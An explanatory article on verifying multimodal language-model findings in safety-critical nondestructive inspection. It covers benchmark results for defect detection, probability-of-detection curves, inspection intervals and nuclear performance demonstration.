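# Verifying language-model findings in safety-critical inspection

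## What is a model-generated finding, and why does it need an independent check?

Nondestructive testing examines a part while leaving it fit for use. Inspectors rely on it to find cracks, corrosion and other flaws in aircraft, reactors, pipelines and bridges before those flaws cause a leak or a break. Trained people have traditionally read the resulting images and signals, but multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, can now read some of the same data and write an inspection report. The core of such a report is a *finding*, a claim that a flaw of a given type and size lies at a given place, often with a severity and a recommended action. Some findings are wrong, and a model can also miss a real flaw, so someone or something has to check the result before a repair crew or a plant manager acts on it.

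Four methods come up most often. In ultrasonic testing, a probe sends high-frequency sound into the part. Cracks and other boundaries in the material return echoes, and an echo's arrival time gives the depth of the boundary. Radiographic testing passes X-rays or gamma rays through the part onto film or a digital detector, where a gas pore stands out because it absorbs less radiation than the metal around it. In eddy current testing, a coil carrying alternating current induces currents in a conductive part. A crack diverts these currents, which changes the coil's electrical response. Visual testing means looking at the surface by eye or with a camera, sometimes mounted on a drone.

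### From scan to signature

An ultrasonic examination of a pipe weld in a nuclear plant shows how raw data becomes a decision. *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* (Sanquist and Harrison, 2021) describes the steps of an encoded examination, in which a drive mechanism moves the probe and an encoder records its position. Technicians verify the calibration on a reference block, mount the scanner on the pipe and scan a short stretch first to check that the data are good enough. Then they scan the whole weld, and an analyst confirms that the recording covers the required volume.

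An analyst interprets the data afterwards, away from the pipe. The analyst has the raw waveform, a view of the weld from above, a side view, and a view of the pipe unrolled into a flat strip. Gates limit the display to echoes within a chosen range of strength and arrival time. A response that stands out is an *indication*, which may come from a crack or from the geometry of the weld. The analyst classifies each indication as flaw or geometry and measures the size and depth of anything that looks like a flaw. The analyst also records the dismissed indications in enough detail to help the next examination.

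ASTM's *Standard Terminology for Nondestructive Examinations* (2022) defines the terms for these steps, and ASTM (2026), a later edition, keeps the same sequence. Interpretation classifies an indication as false if something other than an imperfection caused it, nonrelevant if its cause is not grounds for rejection, or relevant if it needs evaluation. Evaluation then determines whether to accept or reject the part. A *flaw* is an imperfection that testing may be able to detect. It becomes a *defect* only when its size, shape, location or other properties fail the acceptance criteria, so an acceptable weld can contain flaws. The final, formal decision is called the *disposition*. For a part already in service, the options usually include monitoring and repair as well as acceptance and rejection.

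The process can fail in two ways. A *false call* reports a flaw where there is none, and may lead people to cut into a sound weld. A *missed flaw* stays in the part, which returns to service.

A person signs for the result of an inspection. The *Ultrasonic Examination Report* (2025), a blank form from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) in the United States, has one row for each indication, with columns for location, depth, length, peak amplitude, and acceptance or rejection. Below the rows, the examiner enters a name, certification level, signature and date. Where the job requires it, a Level III examiner, the highest of the usual certification grades, also signs. Other operators have their own sign-off rules. Lindgren (2023), in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, describes algorithms already in use that the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed to screen inspection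 data. The inspector still reviews their output and makes the final determination on each indication.

### How a model produces a finding

A language model that replaced or assisted the analyst would start from an image. For ultrasonic data, that image is a rendered view, and the model does not receive anything the gates cut out of it. An image encoder converts the image into lists of numbers. The language part of the model then produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, choosing each by its probability given those numbers and the text so far.

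In *INSIGHTX AGENT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted a seven-billion-parameter model to X-ray inspection of aluminium castings. Part of the training minimised −Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, V), where tᵢ is the next token of a training text and V stands for the image features. This sum is small when the model gives high probability to the words in the training text. It does not measure whether those words correctly describe the metal, so the model's accuracy about a part depends entirely on the quality of the training texts.

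The texts used to train a model can be weak. In *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation*, Malikussaid and Gohar (2026) trained a small model to write maintenance reports for wind turbine blades, using 947 example reports written by a larger language model. A consultant reviewed 95 of the examples and rejected 17. At that rate, the consultant would also have rejected about 150 of the 852 unreviewed reports.

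Detail can also be lost at the input. Malikussaid and Gohar point out that many image encoders shrink every picture to 336 by 336 pixels or less. Their original drone photographs measure 5,280 by 2,970 pixels, so shrinking one to 336 by 336 would cut its pixel count by a factor of about 139. A crack ten pixels wide, measured along the photograph's long side, would end up less than one pixel wide. Newer models often accept larger images, and an operator can cut a photograph into tiles, but anyone using a finding needs to know what resolution the model worked from.

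### One finding, seven claims

Suppose a model returns this finding for a pipe weld: "Crack at the inner surface, 210 mm clockwise from the top mark, 30 mm long and 2.4 mm deep. Severity high. Exceeds the 2.0 mm depth limit in section 5 of the acceptance procedure. Repair before restart. Confidence 95%." Apart from the confidence figure, the finding contains seven claims, and each can be wrong while others are right.

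| Claim | Wording in the invented finding | A way it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | "Crack" | The echo comes from the shape of the weld root and the metal is sound |
| Place | "Inner surface, 210 mm clockwise" | The crack lies 210 mm anticlockwise, because the model misread the direction of the axis |
| Type | "Crack" | The flaw is a rounded gas pore |
| Size | "30 mm long and 2.4 mm deep" | The true depth is 1.6 mm |
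| Severity | "High" | The flaw sits in a lightly loaded region and is unlikely to grow |
| Rule cited | "2.0 mm depth limit in section 5" | Section 5 covers a different kind of weld, or does not exist |
| Action advised | "Repair before restart" | The procedure asks for a second scan before any repair |

The later claims depend on the earlier ones, so if there is no flaw, every claim after the first row is wrong. Confirming an earlier claim does not confirm the later ones. A second scan can confirm a crack at 210 mm without establishing its depth, and in this example the depth decides the disposition, since 2.4 mm fails the limit and 1.6 mm passes. A single wrong coordinate produces both a false call and a missed flaw, because the repair crew grinds sound metal at one spot while the crack stays in the pipe at another.

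A flaw's type matters because it determines how dangerous a flaw of a given size is. In work on ultrasonic acceptance criteria for welds, the National Academies separate planar flaws, such as cracks, from volumetric ones, such as slag and porosity. Fracture calculations assume that a flaw is a crack. That assumption is very cautious for a smooth, rounded pore, but it would be unsafe to assume that no volumetric flaw has any crack-like geometry.

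Marking the whole finding "confirmed" is therefore not enough, because its parts need different checks. A reviewer can check the rule in a minute by looking up section 5, but confirming the flaw's presence and depth requires evidence from the weld.

### Why fluency, confidence and a second look from the same model are weak evidence

A language model can learn to write like an inspector without its findings being correct. Malikussaid and Gohar use the phrase "Plausibility-Validity Gap" for fluent reports that contain wrong maintenance codes, wrong urgency ratings and procedures that do not exist. In one experiment on 50 blade images, they gave a language model the type of each defect a detector had found and the detector's confidence, but no positions. The model wrote positions anyway, and 58% of its sentences about location contradicted the boxes that annotators had drawn. When the prompt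 included coordinates, the share fell to 14%. These figures are rough, because the sample was small and another language model did the scoring. Even so, the remaining 14% is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that a model cannot invent a position that contradicts coordinates already in its prompt.

The "Confidence 95%" in the invented finding is generated text like the rest. It would be evidence if someone had taken a few hundred findings marked 95%, from similar parts and equipment, examined the parts and found about 95 in every 100 findings correct. Readers can also infer more measurement from the numbers in a published method than took place. Liu and colleagues write the review step of their system as an equation that multiplies a detector's score by three weights between 0 and 1. They then explain that the language model does not compute explicit values for these weights,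 but rates the visual evidence as "strong", "moderate" or "weak". A strong rating leads directly to confirmation. They also fix the model's settings so that the same image and proposals always give the same report, which makes a mistaken rating as repeatable as a correct one.

Asking the model whether it is sure can catch errors that vary from one run to the next. People make such errors too. Sanquist and Harrison cite early research on chest X-rays in which physicians who re-read the same images disagreed with themselves in 20% of cases. But asking again does not address errors that have a stable cause. If shrinking the image erased the crack, it is missing on the second pass too. If the training reports taught the model to call a certain weld-root echo a crack, it makes the same call again because its parameters have not changed. The prompt for the second answer also usually includes the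 first, which can bias the model towards agreeing with it.

Human analysts show a comparable weakness, overreliance on an earlier interpretation, which Sanquist and Harrison call satisfaction of report. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) describes a crack in a reactor-head penetration tube at the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan that eight ultrasonic inspections missed between 2007 and 2018. Analysts took the crack's signal for harmless geometry and compared each new scan with the most recent one, which hid the growth. The case is not evidence about language models, but it shows that repeating an inspection adds little when analysts carry over the first conclusion. An independent check needs different evidence, or at least a method that fails in different ways.

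### Who proposes and who verifies

Any such system has a *proposer*, which searches the data and reports possible findings, and a *verifier*, which confirms each finding, rejects it or refers it for further review. Language models can take either role.

In a model-first arrangement, the language model proposes findings and a verifier checks them. The verifier may be a classical algorithm, a physical measurement, a trained classifier, another language model or a human reviewer. All seven claims and the omissions come from the language model.

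In a detector-first arrangement, a trained detector searches for flaws, and a language model checks its proposals and writes the report. The detector is a neural network that locates or classifies flaws without producing language. In the system Liu and colleagues built, the language model examines each box the detector draws on an X-ray image, looks for imaging artefacts, normal structure and noise that might explain it, and marks it as confirmed, uncertain or rejected. On 143 test images, this review raised the share of reported flaws that were real by about two percentage points and lowered the share of real flaws that were reported by about half a point. The test images came from the same series of castings as the training images, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform on unfamiliar parts. It also does not test self-checking, because a separate network made the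 proposals.

Detector-first systems can look safer than they are because the language model's role changes. It first verifies that a flaw is present, then proposes the severity, the rule and the action, none of which the detector supplied. Those claims need a separate verifier. In Malikussaid and Gohar's pipeline, the language model only writes the report and does not check the detector at all. Their factuality score, assigned by GPT-4o, measures whether the report matches the detector's output, so a report that accurately describes a false call can still get a perfect score.

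### Checking a finding and searching again

A verifier that receives a list of findings can remove false calls and correct a wrong depth, but it cannot recover a flaw missing from the list. Someone has to search the data again, without relying on the first result, to find that flaw.

The distinction matters in practice because missed flaws are often visible in the recording. In 2013, a review of data from the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina found a 0.26-inch indication that analysts had missed the year before. Checking the flaws reported in 2012, however carefully, would not have exposed it. At Palisades, analysts had noticed the signal but dismissed it as geometry. A verifier could have caught that error if its list had included dismissed indications as well as reported flaws. Sanquist and colleagues note that neither plant had an independent review of its data.

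Lindgren argues that safety in aviation depends on the largest flaw an inspection could miss, rather than the smallest it can detect. By that measure, missed flaws are more dangerous than false findings. A system that only checks a model's proposed findings can't recover the flaws the model missed, and it adds to them whenever the verifier rejects a true finding.

Double reading is the established form of a second search. Two analysts each go through the complete data set without seeing the other's results, then compare notes when both have finished. This requires a second full analysis. Sanquist and Harrison recommend the practice for encoded examinations. They interviewed three of the four major vendors in US nuclear plants and found one that did it routinely.

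## How accurate are language models' findings before any check?

How much work a verifier has to do depends on how often the proposer is wrong and which claims it gets wrong. Researchers measure these errors with benchmarks, fixed sets of images with known answers. Four benchmarks from 2026 cover inspection images.

*Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) merged 12 public collections of building photographs into a benchmark called DefectBench. *FORGE* (Jian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on manufactured parts such as nuts and screws. *LDU-Bench* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used electron-microscope images from lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns onto chips. *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (Quan, 2026) based its benchmark on three years of drone and field photographs of power equipment.

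| Benchmark | Material | Some of the models tested, with release dates |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 487 photographs of building exteriors | GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 (mid-2025), GPT-4o (2024) |
| Jian and colleagues | About 12,000 samples: photographs and rendered 3D scans of parts | Kimi-K2.5 (early 2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) |
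| Ji and colleagues | 1,761 microscope images of circuits | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5V-Turbo, MiniMax-M3, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemma 4 (all 2026) |
| Quan | Test images from a private set of 26,803 photographs | Step3, GLM-4.5V, Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemma 3 (2025), DeepSeek-VL2 (2024) |

The leading laboratories have since released newer models, so these scores may understate what current models can do. In the benchmarks, "defect" means any visible damage, including damage within acceptance limits.

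### Detecting a defect and describing it are separate skills

Ji and colleagues split the review of a chip image into four tasks: decide whether there is a defect, name its type, draw a box around it, and give its probable cause. They ran each task separately, so a wrong answer to one did not affect the next.

| Model | Presence | Type | Location | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.201 | 0.492 | 0.409 |
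| GLM-5V-Turbo | 0.884 | 0.408 | 0.353 | 0.297 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.909 | 0.239 | 0.338 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.856 | 0.249 | 0.269 | 0.376 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.876 | 0.266 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.504 | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.080 |

All scores run from 0 to 1. The first two columns show macro-F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Macro-F1 averages F1 over the categories, so a rare defect type counts as much as a common one.

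The five commercial models are good at detecting that something is wrong. Gemma 4, a smaller model that anyone can download, does about as well as chance. A model's presence score is a poor guide to its scores in the other columns. GPT-5.4 has the best score on three tasks but the second worst on naming the type of problem.

### Naming the type

The task is difficult partly because chip factories define defect types differently, and a general model has no information about which definitions apply. When Ji and colleagues added short definitions to the prompt for pairs of easily confused types, GPT-5.4's score on those pairs rose from 0.480 to 0.604. People find the labels hard too. An independent relabelling of 100 images matched the original labels in 79% of cases, but disagreement of that size does not explain scores of 0.2 to 0.4.

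Models do better with broad categories. In the test by Zhong and colleagues, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.844 on four broad classes of building damage. Most models tended to name too many classes. Gemini 3 Flash found 97% of the damage classes present, but more than 40% of the classes it named were not in the picture.

Models scored lowest when the categories were narrow. Quan used 31 defect types and listed them in the prompt. Without examples, eight of the nine models named the right defect in fewer than 5% of cases, and the ninth, Step3, reached 14.5%. Random picks from the list would score about 3%, but four models scored 0.0%, so they were probably not choosing from the list. Quan counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact label, so the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish a model that missed the damage and answered "no defects" from one that described the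 damage in other words.

Labelled examples improved the results a great deal. With one example per category available for the prompt, Qwen3-VL-30B rose from zero to 39.9%. With five per category, the best model, Gemma 3 27B, reached 44.2%. Each example came with its label and a score for its similarity to the test image, so a model could sometimes have answered correctly by copying the label of the most similar example.

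Language models did poorly at identifying surface damage on manufactured parts, even with only five options. Jian and colleagues asked 18 models to classify a part as cracked, cut, deformed, dented or good. The models scored between 9% and 28%, compared with 20% for guessing. Two solved examples raised the best score to 47%. The same models did much better at finding the wrong part in a photographed batch, where the best scored 76% without examples. One weakness of the surface damage test is that the researchers simulated the damage on 3D scans and showed the models three flat views, which may have hidden shallow dents.

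### Locating, counting and sizing

To score a location, Ji and colleagues combined two quantities for each image:

score = 2 × IoU × C / (IoU + C)

IoU (intersection over union) is the area shared by the model's box and the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. C is the share of the true region that falls inside the model's box. The formula penalises oversized boxes. A box around the whole image always contains the defect, so C is 1, but its average score is 0.066. GPT-5.4 scores far higher, at 0.492, but its boxes are still too loose for a reviewer who needs to know which part of a dense circuit to examine.

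Gemini 3 Pro was the best model at locating damage in building photographs. About 36% of its boxes matched a marked defect, and it found 53% of the marked defects. In Zhong and colleagues' results, successive OpenAI models located damage better, with F1 scores of 0.010 for GPT-4o, 0.104 for GPT-5.1 and 0.236 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Their scores for naming damage stayed between 0.75 and 0.80. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking had the best naming score but scored only 0.065 on location.

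Models describe the positions of defects in words much better than they draw boxes around them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.839 on questions about how defects relate to each other, such as whether cracks spread from a broken patch. A report can therefore describe the layout of damage convincingly but give coordinates that send a repair crew to the wrong place.

Counting errors look small until one considers how few defects each picture contains. The building images average about three defects each. Gemini 3 Pro's count for each type was off by 0.84 on average, or 48% of the true number. (The article's text credits Claude Opus 4.1 with near-perfect crack counts, but the results table puts its average error at 1.12 cracks.)

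None of the four benchmarks tests size in physical units. Zhong and colleagues come closest by having image-generating models trace the outline of the damage. The best outlines had an average IoU of 0.74 with the true ones. The researchers scored only regions where a detection step had already placed the damage, so the test does not measure how well the models find it. Converting a pixel outline to millimetres also requires a scale, and an ordinary photograph does not show how deep a crack goes. In the pipe-weld example, whether the weld passed depended only on depth, which none of these benchmarks tests.

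### Explaining the cause and grading severity

Ji and colleagues scored how well models identified the cause of a defect. They gave full credit for the cause that experts had assigned and half credit for a related one, with a smaller weight for matching keywords. The best score was 0.409. They also had people rate 250 of the explanations. Only 1.2% contained invented evidence, and nearly all mentioned relevant features of the image, but the best cause score on that subset was 0.216. The models mostly described real features and then drew the wrong conclusion from them, so a reviewer who checks only whether the cited evidence is visible would pass many wrong explanations. Some of the failures may be unavoidable, because an engineer would normally also consult process logs, which the models did not have.

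Quan gave the models access to the official standard for rating severity. Five models assigned the right grade in 32% to 43% of all cases, but in 90% to 93% of the cases where they had named the defect correctly. Step3, given five examples, named 40.0% of defects correctly and graded 91.0% of those correctly. Multiplying these rates gives 36.4%, close to the measured overall rate of 36.3%. Most grading errors therefore started as naming errors, and a verifier that corrected the name could prevent many of them.

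### The bridge study has no physical check

The four benchmarks use real or artificial images of surfaces. *Automated Interpretation of Non-Destructive Evaluation Contour Maps Using Large Language Models* (Darji, Liao and Liao, 2025) uses data from inside a structure, in the form of five contour maps of one Mississippi bridge deck from a federal database. Each map colours the deck by a measured value: depth of concrete over the reinforcing steel, loss of radar signal, electrical resistivity, echo frequency after a tap on the surface, or stiffness. Nine models described the maps, and five language models then summarised the descriptions from the best four.

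Researchers and one domain expert rated the descriptions for relevance, usefulness, coverage and specificity. ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and CogVLM2 received full marks. Darji and colleagues conclude that language models could save time "without compromising accuracy", but they report no comparison with the physical condition of the deck and do not mention drilled cores, hammer soundings or repair records. The ratings therefore do not show whether the concrete was damaged where the models reported damage.

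The two published outputs mostly identify different places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output lists 0–50, 80–100 and 220–250 feet along the deck as the areas of most concern. ChatGPT-4's summary gives the most evidence for damage at 50–80 and 160–200 feet, neither of which overlaps with Claude's areas. The summary also lists three stretches with low resistivity, two of which partly overlap with Claude's areas. The outputs also differ on the colours of the resistivity map. Blue is low resistivity in Claude's output, but blue and green are high in the summary, so at least one is wrong. The summary is also inconsistent, because it describes the red areas as high too. ChatGPT-4 still received full marks as a summariser, including in a category that covered technical correctness.

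Agreement between the outputs would not have shown whether the deck is damaged at 60 feet, because models that look at the same map can misread its colour scale in the same way. A language model that summarises their text has no measurement to test it against. An engineer has to examine the concrete at that point to find out.

### Why the findings go wrong

Loss of image detail is one cause of the models' errors. Malikussaid and Gohar ran three older language models on 70 images of wind turbine blades, which the models shrank from 640 by 640 pixels to 336 by 336. GPT-4V (2023) found 22% of the defects in the classes the researchers treated as small, while a trained detector working on the full-size images found 85%. The gap overstates the effect of shrinking, because the detector had learned from 325 images in the same collection and the language models had not. Testing one model on the same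 defects at several resolutions would isolate the effect. Resolution cannot explain all the errors, since Ji and colleagues sent GPT-5.4 the original images at the high-detail setting and it still named and located defects poorly.

Another cause is that training includes too few examples of flaws. In Quan's test, general models recognised poles and conductors far better than fuses and surge arresters, which are rarer in everyday pictures. Jian and colleagues trained a small model on their own labelled data and nearly doubled its accuracy at spotting the wrong part among types it had not trained on. They conclude that the models lack manufacturing knowledge but see well enough, because four of five models matched labelled parts to coordinates at least 97.6% of the time. But finding a whole screw in a photograph is much easier than seeing a hairline crack, so their conclusion holds for identifying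 parts but is unproven for surface flaws.

A model can also lose detail while it reasons. *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (Yeh, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may not reliably keep the local evidence of a defect as it works towards an answer. The building results are consistent with this. The version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons at length before answering scored higher than the standard version at naming damage (0.844 against 0.717) but lower at locating it (0.065 against 0.234).

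Models are most likely to invent details when a report requires information they don't have. The chip explanations contained few invented details because the evidence was in the image, but a photograph of a blade doesn't show the repair procedure. In Malikussaid and Gohar's pipeline, an expert could trace only 41% of the recommended actions to the applicable procedure. The share rose to 89% when software added the procedure's text to the prompt.

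Errors also carry over from one step to the next. Zhong and colleagues asked their questions in one continuous conversation, so a wrong name early on became part of the prompt for later answers. One model then drew boxes in the right places but labeled them wrongly. Quan let models act as agents that could fetch camera images, search a knowledge base, write reports and send alerts. GLM-4.5V chose the right tool 80% of the time but completed only 30% of its tasks. At 80% per step, a chain of three steps succeeds only about half the time. If a model failed to fetch an image, the later steps often had nothing to work on. Some models also created inspection tasks for equipment that did not exist.

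### What the benchmarks leave out

Multiple-choice questions make the task easier than real inspection, where an inspector's questions are open-ended. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises an earlier industrial benchmark, MMAD, on these grounds. The same objection applies to the tests by Jian and colleagues, who always gave the model a short list of possible answers.

A more serious omission is that none of the benchmarks reports how detection changes as a flaw gets larger. Malikussaid and Gohar put whole defect classes in their "small" group, regardless of each flaw's measured size. A model that finds 90% of all cracks might miss every short one, and an operator could not tell from the average which cracks would stay in service.

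The mix of test images also differs from what most real inspections find, where nearly all of the material is sound. Zhong and colleagues drew their test photographs from four classes of damage, with no separate class of sound walls. Quan kept the natural imbalance between common and rare defect types, but reports no false-call rate for sound equipment.

Suppose a model detects 95% of flaws and raises a false call on 5% of sound images. In a test set split evenly between flawed and sound images, 95% of the flaws it reports are real. If a plant gives the same model 10,000 images, of which ten show a flaw, it will report nine or ten real flaws and about 500 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the flaws it reports will be real, because so few images show a flaw. An operator planning such an inspection would need the number of false calls per weld, blade or metre of pipe, and none of these benchmarks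 reports it.

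## What reliability does regulated inspection require, and how is it demonstrated?

Regulated inspection requires an estimate of how likely an inspection is to find a flaw of a particular size, and a measure of how much evidence supports that estimate. Average benchmark scores provide neither. Engineers obtain both by testing inspections on parts with flaws of known size, then use the results to decide how long a part can stay in service before its next inspection.

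### The probability of detection curve

*Probability of detection* (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds an existing flaw of a given size. POD usually rises with flaw size along an S-shaped curve, from near 0 for tiny flaws to near 1 for large ones. An ideal curve would jump from 0 to 1 at the size at which flaws start to matter. An inspection with a POD of 1 at every size would be useless because it would report every harmless scratch. In aviation, the usual guide to measuring the curve is the US Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (MIL-HDBK-1823A, 2009).

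Many tests record only a hit or a miss for each flaw. Analysts then often fit a logistic curve:

POD(a) = exp(β₀ + β₁a) / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁a))

Here a is the flaw size, and β₀ and β₁ are the values that make the observed hits and misses most probable. The same equation can be written as ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = β₀ + β₁a. At a POD of 90% the left side is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the size found 90% of the time is

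a90 = (2.2 − β₀) / β₁

Suppose a test gives β₀ = −4 and β₁ = 3.1 per millimetre. Then a90 is 2.0 mm. The POD is about 29% for a 1 mm crack and above 99% for a 3 mm crack.

This a90 is an estimate, and in about half of similar experiments it would be smaller than the true value. Engineers therefore use a more cautious figure, a90/95, which would be larger than the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments. In the example, it might be 2.6 mm. Testing more flaws usually brings a90/95 closer to a90, so a good inspection can have a large a90/95 because it was tested on few flaws.

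Like Lindgren, the Department of Defense cares more about the largest crack a system can miss than the smallest it can find. Finding one 0.3 mm crack shows that the system can detect a crack that small, but a 5 mm crack could still be in the part. Because an inspection could in principle miss a crack of any size, a90/95 serves as a practical substitute for the largest crack it can miss, though the inspection may still miss one in ten cracks of that size.

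### How POD sets the inspection interval

In damage tolerance analysis, engineers assume that a part left its last inspection with a crack. They often take a90/95 as the size of that crack and calculate how long it would take to grow to the critical size, at which the part could break under load. A common rule schedules the next inspection at half that time, which leaves a second chance to find the crack. *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018), a bulletin on aircraft structures, is about choosing the starting size.

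If a crack grows in proportion to its length, the time available is

T = (1/k) × ln(critical size / starting size)

where k is the growth rate. Take a crack that doubles in length every 2,000 flight hours and becomes critical at 16 mm. If a90/95 is 2 mm, the crack needs three doublings, or 6,000 hours, and the interval is 3,000 hours. If a90/95 is 4 mm, the interval falls to 2,000 hours, and at 8 mm it is 1,000. A less capable inspection can therefore still be acceptable if the operator repeats it more often, as long as a90/95 stays well below the critical size.

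The second chance has less value if both inspections fail for the same reason. At Palisades, eight inspections missed the same crack.

### How many flaws a test needs

Suppose an operator wants to show that an inspection has a probability of detection (POD) of at least 90% for cracks of one size. If the POD were exactly 90% and the results were independent, the chance of finding all n cracks would be 0.9ⁿ. For 29 cracks this is about 0.047, and it would be lower still if the POD were below 90%. Finding all 29 therefore demonstrates 90% POD at 95% confidence. For 28 cracks the chance is about 0.052, slightly above the 5% limit.

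For any required POD p, the number of cracks is ln(0.05) / ln(p), rounded up.

| POD to demonstrate, at 95% confidence | Flaws needed with no miss | Flaws needed if the plan allows one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

One miss in the 29-crack test lowers the confidence in 90% POD from 95% to 80%, because an inspection with a true POD of 90% would miss at most one crack with probability 0.9²⁹ + 29 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁸, or about 0.20. At 95% confidence, 28 detections out of 29 support a POD of only about 85%. The operator cannot keep adding cracks until the result passes, because the calculation assumes a plan fixed before the test. A plan that allows one miss needs 46 cracks to demonstrate 90% POD at 95% confidence.

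Good inspections also often fail the test. A system with a true POD of 95% has a 23% chance of finding all 29 cracks, and one with a POD of 99% fails about a quarter of the time. To pass reliably, an operator needs either a much better inspection than the claim requires or a larger test.

These figures apply to a single flaw size. Testing each size separately would take many flaws, so a POD study uses flaws of various sizes and fits one curve to all the results. The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 flaws for hit/miss results, and 120 for a significantly more precise estimate. If the equipment also records the strength of each response, the minimum is 40, because signal strength carries more information than a yes or no. A language model that reports "crack" or "no crack" gives hit/miss results.

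The saving depends on the curve fitting the data. In one handbook case, a poorly fitting curve gave individual inspectors an a90 of more than an inch, although they had found all 12 flaws larger than about 0.15 inches.

### POD studies in aerospace

A POD study tests the whole inspection, including the people. Under the handbook, the organisers first list everything that could affect the result, such as the inspector, the probe, the calibration and the surface condition. If people judge an image, the list also covers image size, brightness, contrast and processing. The organisers choose inspectors at random from those eligible to do the job, since a test of the best inspector would not represent the others.

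Next, the organisers need test pieces that resemble the real parts. To make a fatigue crack, a laboratory cuts a small starter notch, loads the piece repeatedly until a crack grows from it, and machines the notch away. Technicians measure the cracks under magnification and break some pieces open to check the cracks' shape. The handbook favours crack sizes near a90, because cracks that everyone finds or everyone misses add little information. A good ultrasonic POD experiment may be designed so that inspectors miss about a third of the flaws.

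Inspectors then examine the pieces at their usual workplace, using the usual procedure. In the most rigorous studies, a third party keeps the record of which pieces contain flaws. Analysts fit the probability-of-detection curve, calculate its confidence bounds and estimate the false-call rate.

The handbook sets no universal limit on false calls and leaves the required precision to the contract. It recommends at least three times as many sound sites as flawed ones, at least 100 sound sites to show a false-call rate below 1%, and at least 1,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. These minimums are too low for 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic as for detections, 100 sites without a false call show only that the rate is below about 3%, and showing a rate below 1% takes 299 such sites.

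After the demonstration, the operator may change the process settings only if another demonstration shows the effect of the change. For a language model, the equivalent settings would reasonably include the model version, the prompt and the software that turns scan data into images.

Corrosion poses an extra difficulty because a POD curve needs a size that anyone can measure the same way. A patch of corrosion has an area, a maximum depth and a volume of lost metal, and two patches with the same area can produce very different signals. Someone has to choose the measure before testing whether a model can find corrosion.

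### Performance demonstration in nuclear inspection

Nuclear plants in the United States rely on a pass/fail examination called performance demonstration. Appendix VIII to Section XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code sets the requirements for ultrasonic inspection, with separate supplements for different components. Candidates look for flaws in test pieces without knowing where the flaws are, and must measure flaw depth accurately enough to pass. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, hosts the programme and keeps the flaw data confidential.

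EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2018) analyses results from reactor pressure vessel tests, in which automated equipment scans the wall from the inside.

| Region of the vessel wall | Candidates included | Flaw size at which POD reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | Passed | 5.3 mm |
| Inner | Passed, plus those who failed with one miss | 11.4 mm |
| Outer | Passed | 12.2 mm |
| Outer | Passed, plus those who failed with one miss | 22.6 mm |

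EPRI takes the gap between the groups as evidence that the examination screens out weaker candidates. Some of the gap would appear even if all candidates were equally skilled, because excluding those who failed also excludes many of the misses. So the people who passed will probably do somewhat worse in later inspections than their curve suggests.

The curves also provide little information about small flaws. The Code sets a minimum flaw size, so the tests contain few small ones, and EPRI advises against interpreting the results below 2.5 mm. For candidates who passed the inner-wall test, the fitted equation gives a POD of 96% for a flaw of zero size. The curve never falls to 90%, so it has no meaningful a90.

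Meyer and Holmes (2022), in *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections*, explain that the programme exists to qualify procedures, not to fully characterise their performance. They compared its results on pipe welds with those of two international research trials, PINC and PARENT. For welds in smaller pipes, the probability of detection (POD) curve from the qualification data was flatter, higher for small flaws and lower for large ones. The flaws, the analysis and the mix of hits and misses all differed, so the comparison does not show which curve is closest to performance in a plant.

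Candidates can pass the depth test and still make large errors. The limit on a candidate's root mean square error, an average that gives extra weight to big mistakes, is 3.8 mm for the inner wall and 6.4 mm for the outer wall. Candidates who passed tended to oversize small flaws and undersize large ones. EPRI estimates that, with an acceptance limit of 3.8 mm, a 2.5 mm flaw in the inner wall has a 72% chance of being reported as above the limit. For a flaw of exactly 3.8 mm, the chance is 82%. Oversizing these flaws errs on the side of safety, but it could lead an operator to repair a flaw that is within limits. A measurement with this tolerance could not show whether the crack in the invented pipe-weld finding was 2.4 mm or 1.6 mm deep.

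The examination also limits false calls. The test pieces include sound sections, and a candidate who reports flaws in too many of them fails. The false-call rate depends on the section length the organisers choose. Ten false calls in ten metres of sound weld give a rate of 10% with 100 mm sections, but 5% with 50 mm sections. PINC and PARENT used different section lengths. Meyer and Holmes give this as one reason why the two trials' POD curves differ, since both trials included false calls when fitting the curves.

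### Why accuracy, F1 and average precision fall short

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If ten images in 10,000 show a flaw, a program that always answers "no flaw" is 99.9% accurate but misses every flaw.

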